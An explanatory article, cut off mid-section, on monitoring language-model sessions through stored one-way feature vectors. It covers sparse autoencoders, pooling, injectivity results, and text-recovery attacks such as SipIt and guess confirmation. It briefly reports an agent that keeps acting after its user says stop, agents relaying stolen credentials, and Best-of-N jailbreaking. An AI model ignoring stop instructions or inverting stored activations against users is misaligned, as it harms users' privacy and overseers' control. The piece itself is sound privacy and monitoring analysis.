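# Storing one-way feature vectors instead of text to monitor language model sessions

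## Background: why monitors keep records, and what a feature vector is

Companies that serve large language models look for misuse, and the obvious way is to store prompts and responses for some weeks and search them. Many business customers will not accept that and ask for zero data retention (ZDR), which OpenAI defines in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) as a promise not to retain prompts or responses once it has processed a request.

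One proposal for meeting both demands is to discard the text and keep a vector, which is a list of numbers that the provider computes from the model's internal activity during the session. The vector would carry enough information about the session for a monitor to search it later. It would also be one-way, meaning that someone who obtained it could not feasibly recover the words. Whether one vector can do both depends on how the provider builds it and what the monitor needs from it.

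### Attacks that no single request gives away

Suppose someone at a shipping company asks a model on Monday which versions of a file-transfer program have a known security flaw. On Wednesday someone uses the same account to ask for a script that lists every machine on a network and its software versions. On Friday they ask how long a common backup product keeps deleted files, and whether the administrator is notified when someone shortens that period. System administrators routinely ask all of these things. But a person who read the requests together would at least want to know more, because an extortion gang preparing to encrypt a company's files and destroy the backups would ask much the same things in much the same order.

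OpenAI has used a similar example, which appears in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. In it, one conversation covers weaknesses in a company's software, and a later one covers remote access or what security tools can detect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A cruder pattern is Best-of-N jailbreaking, where the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists it among the attacks that become visible only across many requests.

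Anthropic concludes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it at once is not enough, because a monitor has to correlate data across time and accounts. OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic in the summer of 2026 about whether providers should hold customers' text, but it describes the underlying problem in nearly the same terms. It adds a case that involves no attacker, in which an agent keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Both companies were announcing products, and neither announcement gives figures for how many attacks the longer view catches that single-request checks miss. The core of the argument doesn't depend on figures, though, because a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points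 out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

That "something" could be anything from the full text, which is the most informative record a provider could keep, to a classifier's verdict, which is about the least informative. Some providers already keep verdicts. Anthropic, for example, still retains the results of its safety classifiers under its ZDR agreements. But a verdict covers only what the classifier was built to detect at the time of the session. In the shipping case, the monitor would have three results close to "harmless" on file and no way to find out what the three requests had in common.

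A session vector would keep less information than the session's text but more than a verdict. A monitor with six weeks of stored vectors could use them to answer a question nobody had thought of when the sessions ran, for example after a new attack technique comes to light. This is both the main attraction of storing vectors and the main worry, because anyone who stole them could answer some of those questions too.

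### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, around four characters each in ordinary English. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes all the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer adjusts each list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens and partly by applying a transformation learned in training. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and is usually written $h$. Its length is the same at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers.

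Because each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, the activation at token 500 depends on all 499 tokens before it. An activation for the word "it" can therefore carry information about what "it" refers to. This is convenient for a monitor because the activations contain much of what the model has inferred about the conversation, and the model has already computed them.

The individual numbers are hard to interpret, however. Position 17 of the list, for example, does not stand for a topic. A model can represent many more concepts than it has positions. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the representations of concepts overlap, so a single position helps represent several unrelated concepts. A concept tends to correspond to a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of all 4,096 numbers. Researchers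 call a direction a feature if it tends to be active when something recognisable is present in the text, such as a legal citation or a request for a password.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that someone trains separately, on a large number of activations from a model that stays fixed. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes one activation $h$ and computes

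$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b)$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a table of learned weights with one row for each feature, so each row measures how strongly $h$ points in one direction, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets. The result $z$ is much longer than $h$. An SAE for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation might have 65,536 features. The function $f$ makes the result sparse: in the common TopK version it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets everything else to zero. The decoder then goes back the other way,

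$$h' = W_{dec}\,z + b'$$

adding up the directions of the few active features to get an approximation $h'$ of the original activation. Training adjusts all the weights so that $h'$ comes out close to $h$. Nobody tells the network which concepts to look for. People, or other models, attach labels to the features afterwards by examining the passages on which each is active.

The number of features varies widely between SAEs. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI used an SAE for GPT-4o with about 512,000 features, 64 of them active per token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens and then on another 7.7 billion tokens of chat data. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from the interpretability company Goodfire and the Japanese internet group Rakuten, used 32,768 features on Llama 3.1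 8B, eight for each number in the activation.

A monitor needs only the encoder, and Goodfire's set-up doesn't use the decoder. The decoder still matters for privacy, because it is trained along with the encoder and can convert $z$ back into $h'$, an approximation of $h$. This makes $z$ a lossy translation of $h$ rather than a scrambled form of it. How much is lost depends on the model and the layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced $h$ with $h'$, let the rest of the model run, and measured how far its predictions changed. In Llama-3-8B, predictions changed much less when the replacement was made in the later layers than in the early and middle ones, while in the older GPT-2 Small the layer made little difference.

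The 65,536 features match concepts only imperfectly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in March 2025 that SAEs in their current form are far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and that such a set may not exist. Weak activations often do not seem interpretable. In another distortion, known as feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that a general one ought to cover. For example, a hypothetical firearms feature might stay at zero on the name of a particular rifle because that rifle has its own feature. A zero in the list is therefore weak evidence that the concept was absent from the text, and monitoring rules based on features have to allow for this.

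### Probes, and merging many tokens into one vector

A probe is a small classifier whose input is an activation or a list of features and whose output is a score for one property. The usual kind is linear. For a vector $v$ it computes

$$s = w \cdot v + c$$

which multiplies each entry of $v$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $c$. A standard function then turns $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1. To train the probe, someone collects examples with and without the property (harassment, for instance) and fits $w$ and $c$ to separate them. The whole probe is one weight per entry, so running it costs next to nothing.

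A session has many tokens and the plan is to keep one vector, so the provider has to merge them. This is pooling. Write $z_{t,j}$ for the value of feature $j$ at token $t$. Max-pooling keeps the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the session, and mean-pooling keeps the average over the $T$ tokens:

$$v_j = \max_t z_{t,j} \qquad\text{or}\qquad v_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_{t,j}$$

The choice between maximum and mean matters for rare events. Suppose a feature for stolen passwords reaches 6 at one token out of 1,000 and is zero everywhere else. Its maximum is 6, but its mean is only 0.006, which a monitor could easily fail to distinguish from the small values that many features have by chance.

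Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling was crucial for probes on SAE features but made probes on raw activations worse. Feature 17 of an SAE means about the same thing at every token, so its maximum over the session is meaningful. Position 17 of a raw activation is a mixture, and its maximum over 1,000 tokens picks out values that arose for unrelated reasons. Averaging the raw activations, after scaling each to the same length, did substantially worse than using only the last token's activation. The last token also beat the max-pooled features at classifying film reviews as positive or negative when there were few training examples. This is apparently because the model combines information about the whole review there, while the other tokens mostly add noise.

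Feature vectors can also be built in other ways. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of pooling. It also tried binarising, which replaces each value with a 1 or a 0 according to whether it passes a threshold, leaving only a list of which features were active. *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text* used plain averages, which gave one vector per text, with 768 numbers for raw GPT-2 activations and 24,576 for SAE features. A session vector has the same shape, but these texts were only 49 tokens long.

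This evidence is limited for long sessions. The moderation passages in Tillman and Mossing's tests ran to hundreds of tokens, while an agent that works on a software project for an afternoon can go through hundreds of thousands. A maximum can only rise as more tokens come in, so in a very long session a large share of all features will have been active at some point, and the vectors of long sessions will start to resemble each other. Activations also grow in overall size as the context gets longer. Goodfire dealt with this by cutting messages into sections of 128 tokens. A provider would probably have to do something similar and keep a vector for each section of a long session, which weakens the idea of a single small record.

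Pooling also removes the order of the 1,000 lists of features, because their maximum is the same in any order. Some trace of the original word order can still remain in the pooled vector. Each activation depends on the words before it, so the same words in a different order would have produced different features.

### The pipeline, step by step

Put together, the proposed scheme would run like this.

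1. The customer's session runs as usual. The text is present in the provider's memory for as long as the model works on it, and nothing in the scheme changes that.
2. The provider copies the activations at one layer. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about three quarters of the way up the stack. On a very large model the copying takes some engineering. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes the case of Kimi K2, which needs eight processors with a slice of the model on each, so that a careless capture yields fragments or duplicates, and one document's activations arrive in several batches. The alternative is a sidecar, a small second model that processes the same text in parallel and supplies the activations. Goodfire and Rakuten did this with Llama 3.1 8B.
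3. An SAE encoder turns each token's activation into a short list of active features.
4. Pooling merges the lists into one vector for the session.
5. The provider may then reduce or protect the vector. It can drop small values, binarise, keep only a shortlist of features relevant to misuse, add random noise, or encrypt the result. All of these except encryption take something away from the monitor as well as from an attacker. A shortlist also gives up part of the scheme's main attraction, because questions that come up later may concern features that the provider did not keep.
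6. The provider stores the vector together with an account identifier and a time. A monitor needs both in order to connect Monday with Friday. They also tie the record to a customer, however opaque the vector itself may be.
7. The provider deletes the text, the token-level activations and any temporary copies. The customer has to take this on trust, or check it through an audit.
8. Days or weeks later, a monitor queries the stored vectors.

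The last step can take several forms. The simplest is to run a probe over every vector from one account and look at how the scores build up. A monitor could also search for near-duplicates, since a Best-of-N attack should leave hundreds of only slightly different vectors within a few hours. Or it could apply rules that combine features. *GAVEL*, a 2026 paper, proposes such rules for monitoring activations, modelled on the way security teams share detection rules. It breaks activations down into "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or processing a payment, and a rule specifies which combination counts as a given kind of misuse. For the shipping company, a rule might flag any account whose vectors within one month show software flaws, network mapping and the deletion of backups. Combining vectors across sessions in this way is an extension of *GAVEL*, which has no such memory. If the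 attacker uses a different account each day, the monitor also has to compare vectors between customers.

As of late November 2026, no provider has said publicly that it stores feature vectors instead of text to monitor sessions, though the parts of such a system exist separately. Rakuten runs SAE probes on live messages to its AI agents to filter out personal details, but Goodfire's account of the project doesn't mention storing vectors for later use. The cross-session monitoring products that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 work on the customer's actual content and change who holds it or who holds the keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's product keeps prompts and responses for 30 days in the customer's own cloud, where software scans them. A provider could be using feature vectors internally without announcing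 it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had published no technical detail when it previewed its system in August. Still, the scheme as a whole is a proposal, and the evidence for and against it comes from research on its components.

### How much space the vector takes

The figures below do not support the idea that the vector protects the customer by being a small summary of something large. They are illustrative and assume a session of 1,000 tokens, a model with 4,096 numbers per activation at 2 bytes each, and an SAE with 65,536 features, of which 64 are active at each token and 2,000 are active at some point in the session.

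| What the provider keeps | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The text | 1,000 tokens × about 4 characters | about 4 KB |
| Raw activations, one layer | 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | about 8 MB |
| Active features for each token, with values | 1,000 × 64 × 4 bytes | about 256 KB |
| Active features for the whole session, without values | 2,000 × 2 bytes | about 4 KB |
| The same with values | 2,000 × 4 bytes | about 8 KB |

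Two bytes are enough to identify a feature because 65,536 is exactly the number of different values that two bytes can hold.

The raw activations take up about 2,000 times as much space as the text they came from, which is a good reason, apart from privacy, not to store them for every customer. Pooling shrinks the record by the same factor, back to the size of the text, so the reduction does not by itself imply a drastic loss of information.

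Even when both are compressed, the list of active features has more than enough room for the session's text. Specifying which 2,000 of 65,536 features are active takes about 12,900 bits, or 1.6 KB, in the tightest possible code. A strong language model can encode ordinary prose in a few bits per token, which comes to perhaps half a kilobyte for this session. The list may still not contain the whole text, since the encoder may use those bits for other information or repeat itself, but nobody can infer from the file's size that it is safe.

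An encoder could protect the customer by discarding particular information that is hard to guess from what remains. Making the vector much smaller would not be enough by itself, because one bit can record that a session concerned a planned merger.

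## What it means for a stored vector to be one-way

In cryptography, a one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. When someone calls a session vector "non-invertible", they could mean that or several other things. Write $E$ for the encoder, which from here on means the whole procedure that turns a session's text $x$ into its stored vector $v = E(x)$. There are at least four claims to separate:

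- Two different texts can have the same vector, so that $E(x) = E(x')$ for some $x \neq x'$. Mathematicians call this a collision, and they call a function without collisions injective.
- The vector holds too little information to single out the text, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power.
- The vector may well determine the text, but finding the text would take more computation than any realistic attacker can afford.
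- Nobody can learn a sensitive fact from the vector. If $S$ is the fact, then $\Pr(S \mid v) \approx \Pr(S)$, meaning that an attacker who has seen the vector is no better at guessing $S$ than before.

Collisions are the easiest of the four to arrange, but they do very little to keep sensitive facts secret, which is what customers mostly care about. Suppose an encoder discards word order and keeps an alphabetical list of the words. The sentence "Marta Lindqvist takes medication for epilepsy" has six words, so 720 orderings of it share one vector. Nobody can tell from the list which ordering the customer typed, but anyone can see that Marta Lindqvist has epilepsy.

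Secrecy doesn't require collisions either. Encryption has no collisions, since the owner of the key can always recover the exact text, but a thief without the key learns almost nothing from an encrypted file except its length.

Taken literally, the claim that a stored vector hides sensitive facts also rules out monitoring, because monitors learn facts from vectors. If a stored vector shows that a session was about deleting backups, anyone who can read the vector can learn this. The claim only makes sense if we specify which facts the vector should hide and from whom.

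Research papers don't use the word "invertible" consistently. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because several of their components are many-to-one, and instead calls a model invertible if someone can find an inverse in practice. The best-known result in the area uses another definition.

### The injectivity theorem

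A model can give different texts different activations even though some of its components are many-to-one. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers, so it gives (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) the same output. This causes a collision only if actual texts produce both lists, because those are the only lists the model processes. Similarly, rounding to the nearest whole number is many-to-one on the number line as a whole, but it gives 1.2, 5.7 and 9.1 different outputs.

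Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the activations of a typical language model have no collisions at all. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chat models, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. Let $r(s; \theta)$ be the final-layer activation at the last token of the text $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. Then after any finite number $T$ of training steps, with probability one,

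$$s \neq s' \implies r(s; \theta_T) \neq r(s'; \theta_T)$$

for all texts that fit in the model's context window. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point, as with sine or the exponential. This is a realistic assumption for current models. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 of them, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all 18 use nonlinear functions that qualify.

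The proof starts with a single pair of texts and the function

$$g(\theta) = \|r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta)\|^2$$

which is zero exactly when the weights $\theta$ make the two texts collide. This function is real-analytic too, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. So it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two texts. If the texts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything except the embeddings of the token and its position. If they differ earlier, one part of the model makes the last token attend almost entirely to the first place where they differ. Since such weights exist, a random draw lands on the curve with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so it misses all of their curves at once.

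Training does not undo this. A step of gradient descent stretches and bends the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a whole region onto a curve, except on another set of weights with zero volume.

The probability in "almost surely" is over the model's initial weights. For almost every model, every text has a unique activation. Someone could build an exception by giving two words identical embeddings, but random initialisation has zero probability of producing one.

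von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved a version for each layer separately and kept the degenerate case explicit, in which some pair of texts collides whatever the weights are. Such a pair is easy to construct for a model that encodes only the distance between tokens and puts no marker at the start of the text. One word repeated five times and the same word repeated six times will collide, because attention takes averages, and an average of identical vectors doesn't depend on how many there are. A start marker is enough to break the tie, so this is a curiosity for most deployed models. It does show that the step in which Nikolaou and colleagues construct separating weights is doing real work.

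They also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no collisions. A distance below 0.000001 would have counted as a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.129 apart halfway through the layers. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts whose activations were closest together. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

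In a smaller test that bears more directly on privacy, 10,000 different openings from Wikipedia each preceded the same unfinished sentence about the quick brown fox, so that the model's next word was always "dog". The last token's activation still differed clearly from one opening to another, so it carries traces of the earlier text that the model doesn't need to predict the next word.

### What the theorem does not cover

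SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the exact text of a prompt from the activations at every token. They call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that a company that stores them should treat them as the user's text. A blog post with the same title as their paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, makes the same point about companies that store activations believing this respects privacy more than storing the inputs. The argument is fair for a provider that keeps the activation at every token, but it doesn't follow for a session vector, which differs from the theorem's $r(s;\theta)$ in several ways.

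One limitation is rounding. The theorem applies to real numbers, which have unlimited decimal places, and it guarantees no minimum distance between two activations. If two activations differ only in the thirtieth decimal place, a computer will store them as equal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the theorem from activations to the model's output probabilities, mentions the same limitation.

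von Strauss worked out how much rounding is safe. Let $m$ be the distance between the two closest vectors in a set of texts. Rounding each of $d$ numbers to a multiple of $\delta$ moves a vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, and two vectors cannot merge if each moves by less than $m/2$. So rounding creates no collisions as long as

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a vector of 4,096 numbers, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, so if the closest pair is a distance of 1 apart, any rounding step smaller than about 0.016 cannot cause a collision. Larger steps may cause one. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts drawn from film reviews and web text, storing each number in 8 bits caused no collisions, and storing it in 4 bits caused 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit and 8-bit models, but they had rounded the model's weights, which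 does not make the stored activation less precise.

The 1,713 pairs give a customer little reassurance. At 4 bits each, 4,096 numbers still hold 16,384 bits. Among the closest pairs in their own data, Nikolaou and colleagues found snippets of Python code that were identical except for a few blank lines at the end. If rounding merges pairs like these first, the early collisions hide only the number of blank lines at the end of a snippet.

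Pooling can erase differences between texts. The average of 0 and 10 is the same as the average of 5 and 5, and *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) describes how averaging can give nearly the same vector to texts whose tokens are spread out quite differently. Collisions are therefore possible, though not necessarily common. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) found no identical pairs in its sample of averaged vectors of DNA sequences, but adds that such a search proves neither that the vectors are unique nor that anyone can invert them.

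The theorem also doesn't cover feature selection. The TopK cut-off in a sparse autoencoder is not a real-analytic operation, and a provider that keeps only a shortlist of 500 misuse features gives the same vector to any two texts that differ only in other respects. Collisions are then certain, but as with Marta Lindqvist, the important thing is what the colliding texts have in common.

The theorem also gives no estimate of how hard it is to find the text. Nikolaou and colleagues write that designing an efficient algorithm for the last activation alone is nontrivial, and they leave it to future work. Some later papers are unclear about this, such as *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026), which describes SipIt as if it needed only that one activation. A prompt can be very hard to find even when the available data should identify it uniquely. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars,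 Manino and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts using the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, which should identify each prompt uniquely. On a model with 33 million parameters, the search recovered every random prompt of up to three tokens, 86.7 per cent of those with seven tokens and 13.6 per cent of those with ten. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it recovered none of the ten-token prompts.

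Recovering the text is possible here but takes too much computation to be practical. A customer should be careful about relying on that difficulty, because search methods improve. The same paper reports about four times as many exact recoveries as the best earlier method, and a vector stored today has to withstand any search method that exists while someone still has a copy.

### Counting bits

A vector that holds too few bits to reconstruct the text is safer against future algorithms, because no algorithm can recover information that isn't there, but this leaves open how few bits are few enough.

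For the 1,000-token session in the storage table, the list of 2,000 active features can hold $\log_2 \binom{65{,}536}{2{,}000}$, or about 12,900 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, picking out one text among all possible sequences of 1,000 tokens takes $1{,}000 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15{,}600$ bits, so on average about $2^{2{,}700}$ texts share each list. But nearly all of these texts are gibberish. Ordinary English prose of that length needs perhaps 4,000 bits, so there are far fewer sensible texts than lists, and quite possibly no two of them share a list. In that case, the vector would still determine what the customer wrote, despite all the collisions.

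Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this kind of counting into a limit on the attacker. Let $X$ be the text, one of $M$ possibilities, and let $V$ be the vector. Write $H(X \mid V)$ for the uncertainty about the text, in bits, that remains once the attacker has seen the vector. Then the probability $P_e$ that the attacker's best guess is wrong satisfies

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(X \mid V) - 1}{\log_2 M}$$

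The inequality means that if a lot of uncertainty remains, even a perfect guesser will usually be wrong. Suppose the provider keeps only one 8-bit score from each of twenty probes, or 160 bits in total. If the text is equally likely to be any of $2^{4{,}000}$ sensible ones, at least 3,840 bits of uncertainty remain, and the attacker is wrong at least 96 per cent of the time. Direct counting gives a far stronger limit in this case, since 160 bits can distinguish at most $2^{160}$ texts. For the list of 2,000 features, the remaining uncertainty could be zero, and the inequality would then guarantee nothing.

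The 4,000-bit figure assumes an attacker who knows only that the text is English. A real attacker may know much more. If a company's staff all use the same template and only a ten-digit account number changes, an attacker who knows the template is missing only about 33 bits. Twenty scores can hold several times that much information, though these particular scores may not depend on the digits at all.

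Twenty scores are also enough for guess confirmation, where the attacker encodes a suspected text and checks whether the result matches the stored vector. If the scores were independent and evenly spread, an unrelated text would match all twenty with probability $2^{-160}$. Real scores are correlated and cluster near zero, but even if they held only 40 bits of variation, an unrelated text would match by chance about once in a trillion tries. Bell uses a ranking version of this attack, in which the attacker compares one stored activation with those of 50,000 other texts and looks for the nearest.

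A session vector gives some protection against guessing because an attacker must guess the whole session to get an exact match. Max-pooling weakens that protection because a feature's maximum over the session is at least as high as its value anywhere in a document the customer pasted in. An attacker who has the document can therefore check whether all its features are present in the vector, allowing for some change in the activations due to the surrounding text.

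### Why password hashing does not carry over

Websites can store passwords in a form they can't read. They keep a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the password. When the user logs in, they hash what the user typed and compare the two hashes. A good hash function has no visible pattern, and changing one comma in the input flips about half the bits of the output.

Hashes wouldn't work for a monitor because they would only match on exact repeats. The hashes of the prompts in a Best-of-N attack would have nothing visibly in common, and those of the three requests from the shipping company would look as unrelated as the hashes of any other three requests.

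So the stored code has to give similar sessions similar values. A standard way to do this is to draw 256 random directions and record one bit for each, showing whether the vector points along it or against it. If the angle between two vectors is $\alpha$, each bit differs with probability $\alpha/\pi$. Two sessions 18 degrees apart will differ in about 26 of the 256 bits, and two sessions at right angles in about 128. The monitor can find near-duplicates by counting differing bits, and nobody can read the code directly.

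An attacker who has the encoder can also encode a guess and count the bits that differ from the stored vector. Suppose they suspect that a session was about a merger and lack only the names of the buyer and the target, each from a list of 10,000. With a cryptographic hash, they learn nothing until both names are right, so they may have to try 100 million pairs. With a similarity-preserving code, getting just the buyer's name right should slightly reduce the number of differing bits. In the ideal case, they can find one name and then the other in at most 20,000 tries. With real codes, these differences are noisier, especially when the names are a small part of a long session, but the attacker can repeat the process for every part of the text.

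The monitor needs to run the encoder, but an attacker who can also run it can test guesses against stolen vectors. Adding a secret key to the encoder would prevent this, and the monitor, which has the key, could carry on as before. The vector would then be one-way only for people without the key.

### The precedent from biometrics

Engineers who store fingerprints and faces have had the same difficulty for decades. Two scans of one finger never agree exactly, so a system cannot match them by comparing ordinary hashes, and a person whose fingerprint leaks cannot replace it. The standard ISO/IEC 24745 lists three properties that a protected biometric record should have. Irreversibility means nobody can recover the fingerprint from the record. Unlinkability means nobody can tell that records in two databases come from the same person. Renewability means the operator can cancel a leaked record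 and issue a new, independent one from the same finger.

A simple scheme illustrates these properties. Suppose the provider renumbers the 65,536 features in a secret order, different for each customer. Sessions from one customer stay exactly as similar as before, and a monitor who knows the order can run any probe by reordering its weights. The scheme provides partial unlinkability, because a thief can no longer directly match up the vectors of two customers. Its irreversibility is weak, because anyone who obtains the order can undo the renumbering. A thief without the order can start from the features that are active in almost every session, much as people solve simple ciphers by looking for the letter E.

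The other two criteria fit monitoring less well. A fingerprint reader only has to check whether this is the same person, while a session monitor needs richer records so that investigators can ask open questions later. The monitor's purpose also requires linking sessions across days, so unlinkability can at most apply to outsiders. If the provider uses a separate key for each customer, its own monitor has to reverse the keyed transformations to follow an attacker who changes accounts.

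Renewability helps even less. Cancelling a leaked fingerprint record is useful because the thief can no longer open a door with it. But a thief who steals a session vector wants to know what the session was about, and issuing a new vector doesn't affect the copy they already have. The provider also couldn't compute a new vector from scratch, because it has deleted the text.

### Who the attacker is

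Any claim that a vector is one-way should name the person it is supposed to stop. There are four to consider.

A thief who has only the database sees vectors, account identifiers and times. They can count a customer's sessions and find the ones that resemble each other, but they can't test guesses about a session's text unless they can run the encoder. A thief who has also been a customer knows the text behind some of the vectors. With enough of these pairs, they might be able to train a model to predict text from vectors.

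A thief who also has the encoder can confirm guesses, improve them step by step, and produce as many training pairs as they like. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, assume an attacker who has the model's weights, tokenizer and embedding table. Much of this access is easy to get when a provider uses a public model such as Llama 3.1 8B as a sidecar, because the largest part of the encoder is already public and only the sparse autoencoder and any keys remain secret.

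The provider has the encoder, the keys and the customer's identity, and it sees the text while the session runs. Storing a one-way vector does not prevent the provider from also keeping the text, but it can protect past sessions if the provider later changes its mind, for example after a new owner takes over or the terms of service change. To do so, the vector must be hard to turn back into text even for someone who holds every key, so its protection cannot depend on the secret renumbering or anything else the provider can undo.

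A court, or an agency with similar powers, can compel the provider to hand over the vectors and keys or to run a query itself. The court or agency may not need to recover any text. In a trade-secret case, the company suing already has the confidential document and wants to know whether a former employee put it into a chatbot. The provider can encode the document and compare it with the employee's sessions. A close match would be useful evidence even if nobody could turn the stored vector back into words.

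## Recovering the text from token-by-token hidden states

An attacker can recover the text most easily if the provider kept one activation for every token. The session-vector scheme deletes these activations after pooling them, but they exist while the session runs and can remain afterward in a cache, a debugging log or a data set for training probes. Some systems also send them between machines.

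In a chat model, the activation at token $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. An attacker who knows the first 40 tokens can therefore find the next one by trying each of the perhaps 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary until one reproduces the 41st activation. Repeating this for each token recovers a 1,000-token text in at most 1,000 × 50,000, or 50 million, tries, while there are $50{,}000^{1{,}000}$ possible texts of that length.

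### SipIt

SipIt, the algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers text from hidden states one token at a time. The attacker needs a copy of the model and the activations of all tokens at one known layer.

1. Start with an empty prefix.
2. Append a candidate token to the prefix, run the model up to the chosen layer, and read off the activation at the new position.
3. Compare it with the stored activation for that position. If the two agree within a small tolerance, accept the candidate. Otherwise, try another one.
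4. Add the accepted token to the prefix and move on to the next position.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, each activation has two numbers, and the customer typed "sell shares now". The table gives invented activations for each candidate. The attacker tries the words from left to right.

| Prefix so far | buy | sell | shares | now | Stored activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.4) |
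| sell | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.8) |
| sell shares | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.6) |

The attacker finds "sell" on the second try, "shares" on the third and "now" on the fourth. That makes nine tries, although there are 64 possible three-word texts. A word's activation depends on the prefix, so the attacker has to finish one row before computing the next.

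Recovering a text of $T$ tokens takes at most $T \times |V|$ tries, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Only one candidate in each row can match exactly, because of the injectivity theorem. SipIt still finds the right token when the stored activation is slightly wrong, as long as the error is smaller than $\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two closest candidates in the row. In the first row, the closest pair is "sell" and "now", about 0.41 apart, so SipIt finds the right token even with an error of up to 0.2.

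In practice SipIt tries only a small part of the vocabulary. It starts with a provisional embedding for the unknown token, which is the list of numbers that the model's first layer would receive for that token. It adjusts the embedding slightly to bring the resulting activation closer to the stored one, then tries the real token with the nearest embedding. If that token's activation doesn't match the stored one, SipIt rules the token out and adjusts the embedding again.

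On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. Ten of these prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't rely on the text making sense. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 65 minutes for trying candidates in random order. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered every ten-token prompt that Nikolaou and colleagues tried. It tested about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary for each token, or about 270 candidates for Llama.

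Recovering a ten-token prompt from Llama's hidden states took about nine minutes on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a session of 1,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, and probably longer, because each try takes more computation as the prefix grows. That delay would hardly hinder someone who wants to read one particular session, but it is a more serious obstacle for a thief who has a million stolen sessions and no idea which ones are interesting.

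Earlier in 2025, before SipIt, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues published *Hidden No More*, which also recovers prompts from hidden states one token at a time. It uses a language model to rank the candidates, but according to Nikolaou and colleagues, it has to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token and doesn't guarantee exact recovery.

### How the attacker knows that the text is right

In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski tried a different search on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method first adjusts the provisional embedding up to 2,000 times without testing any tokens. It then tests the tokens nearest to the embedding, in order of distance, and accepts the first one that reproduces the stored activation. If none does, it takes the nearest token.

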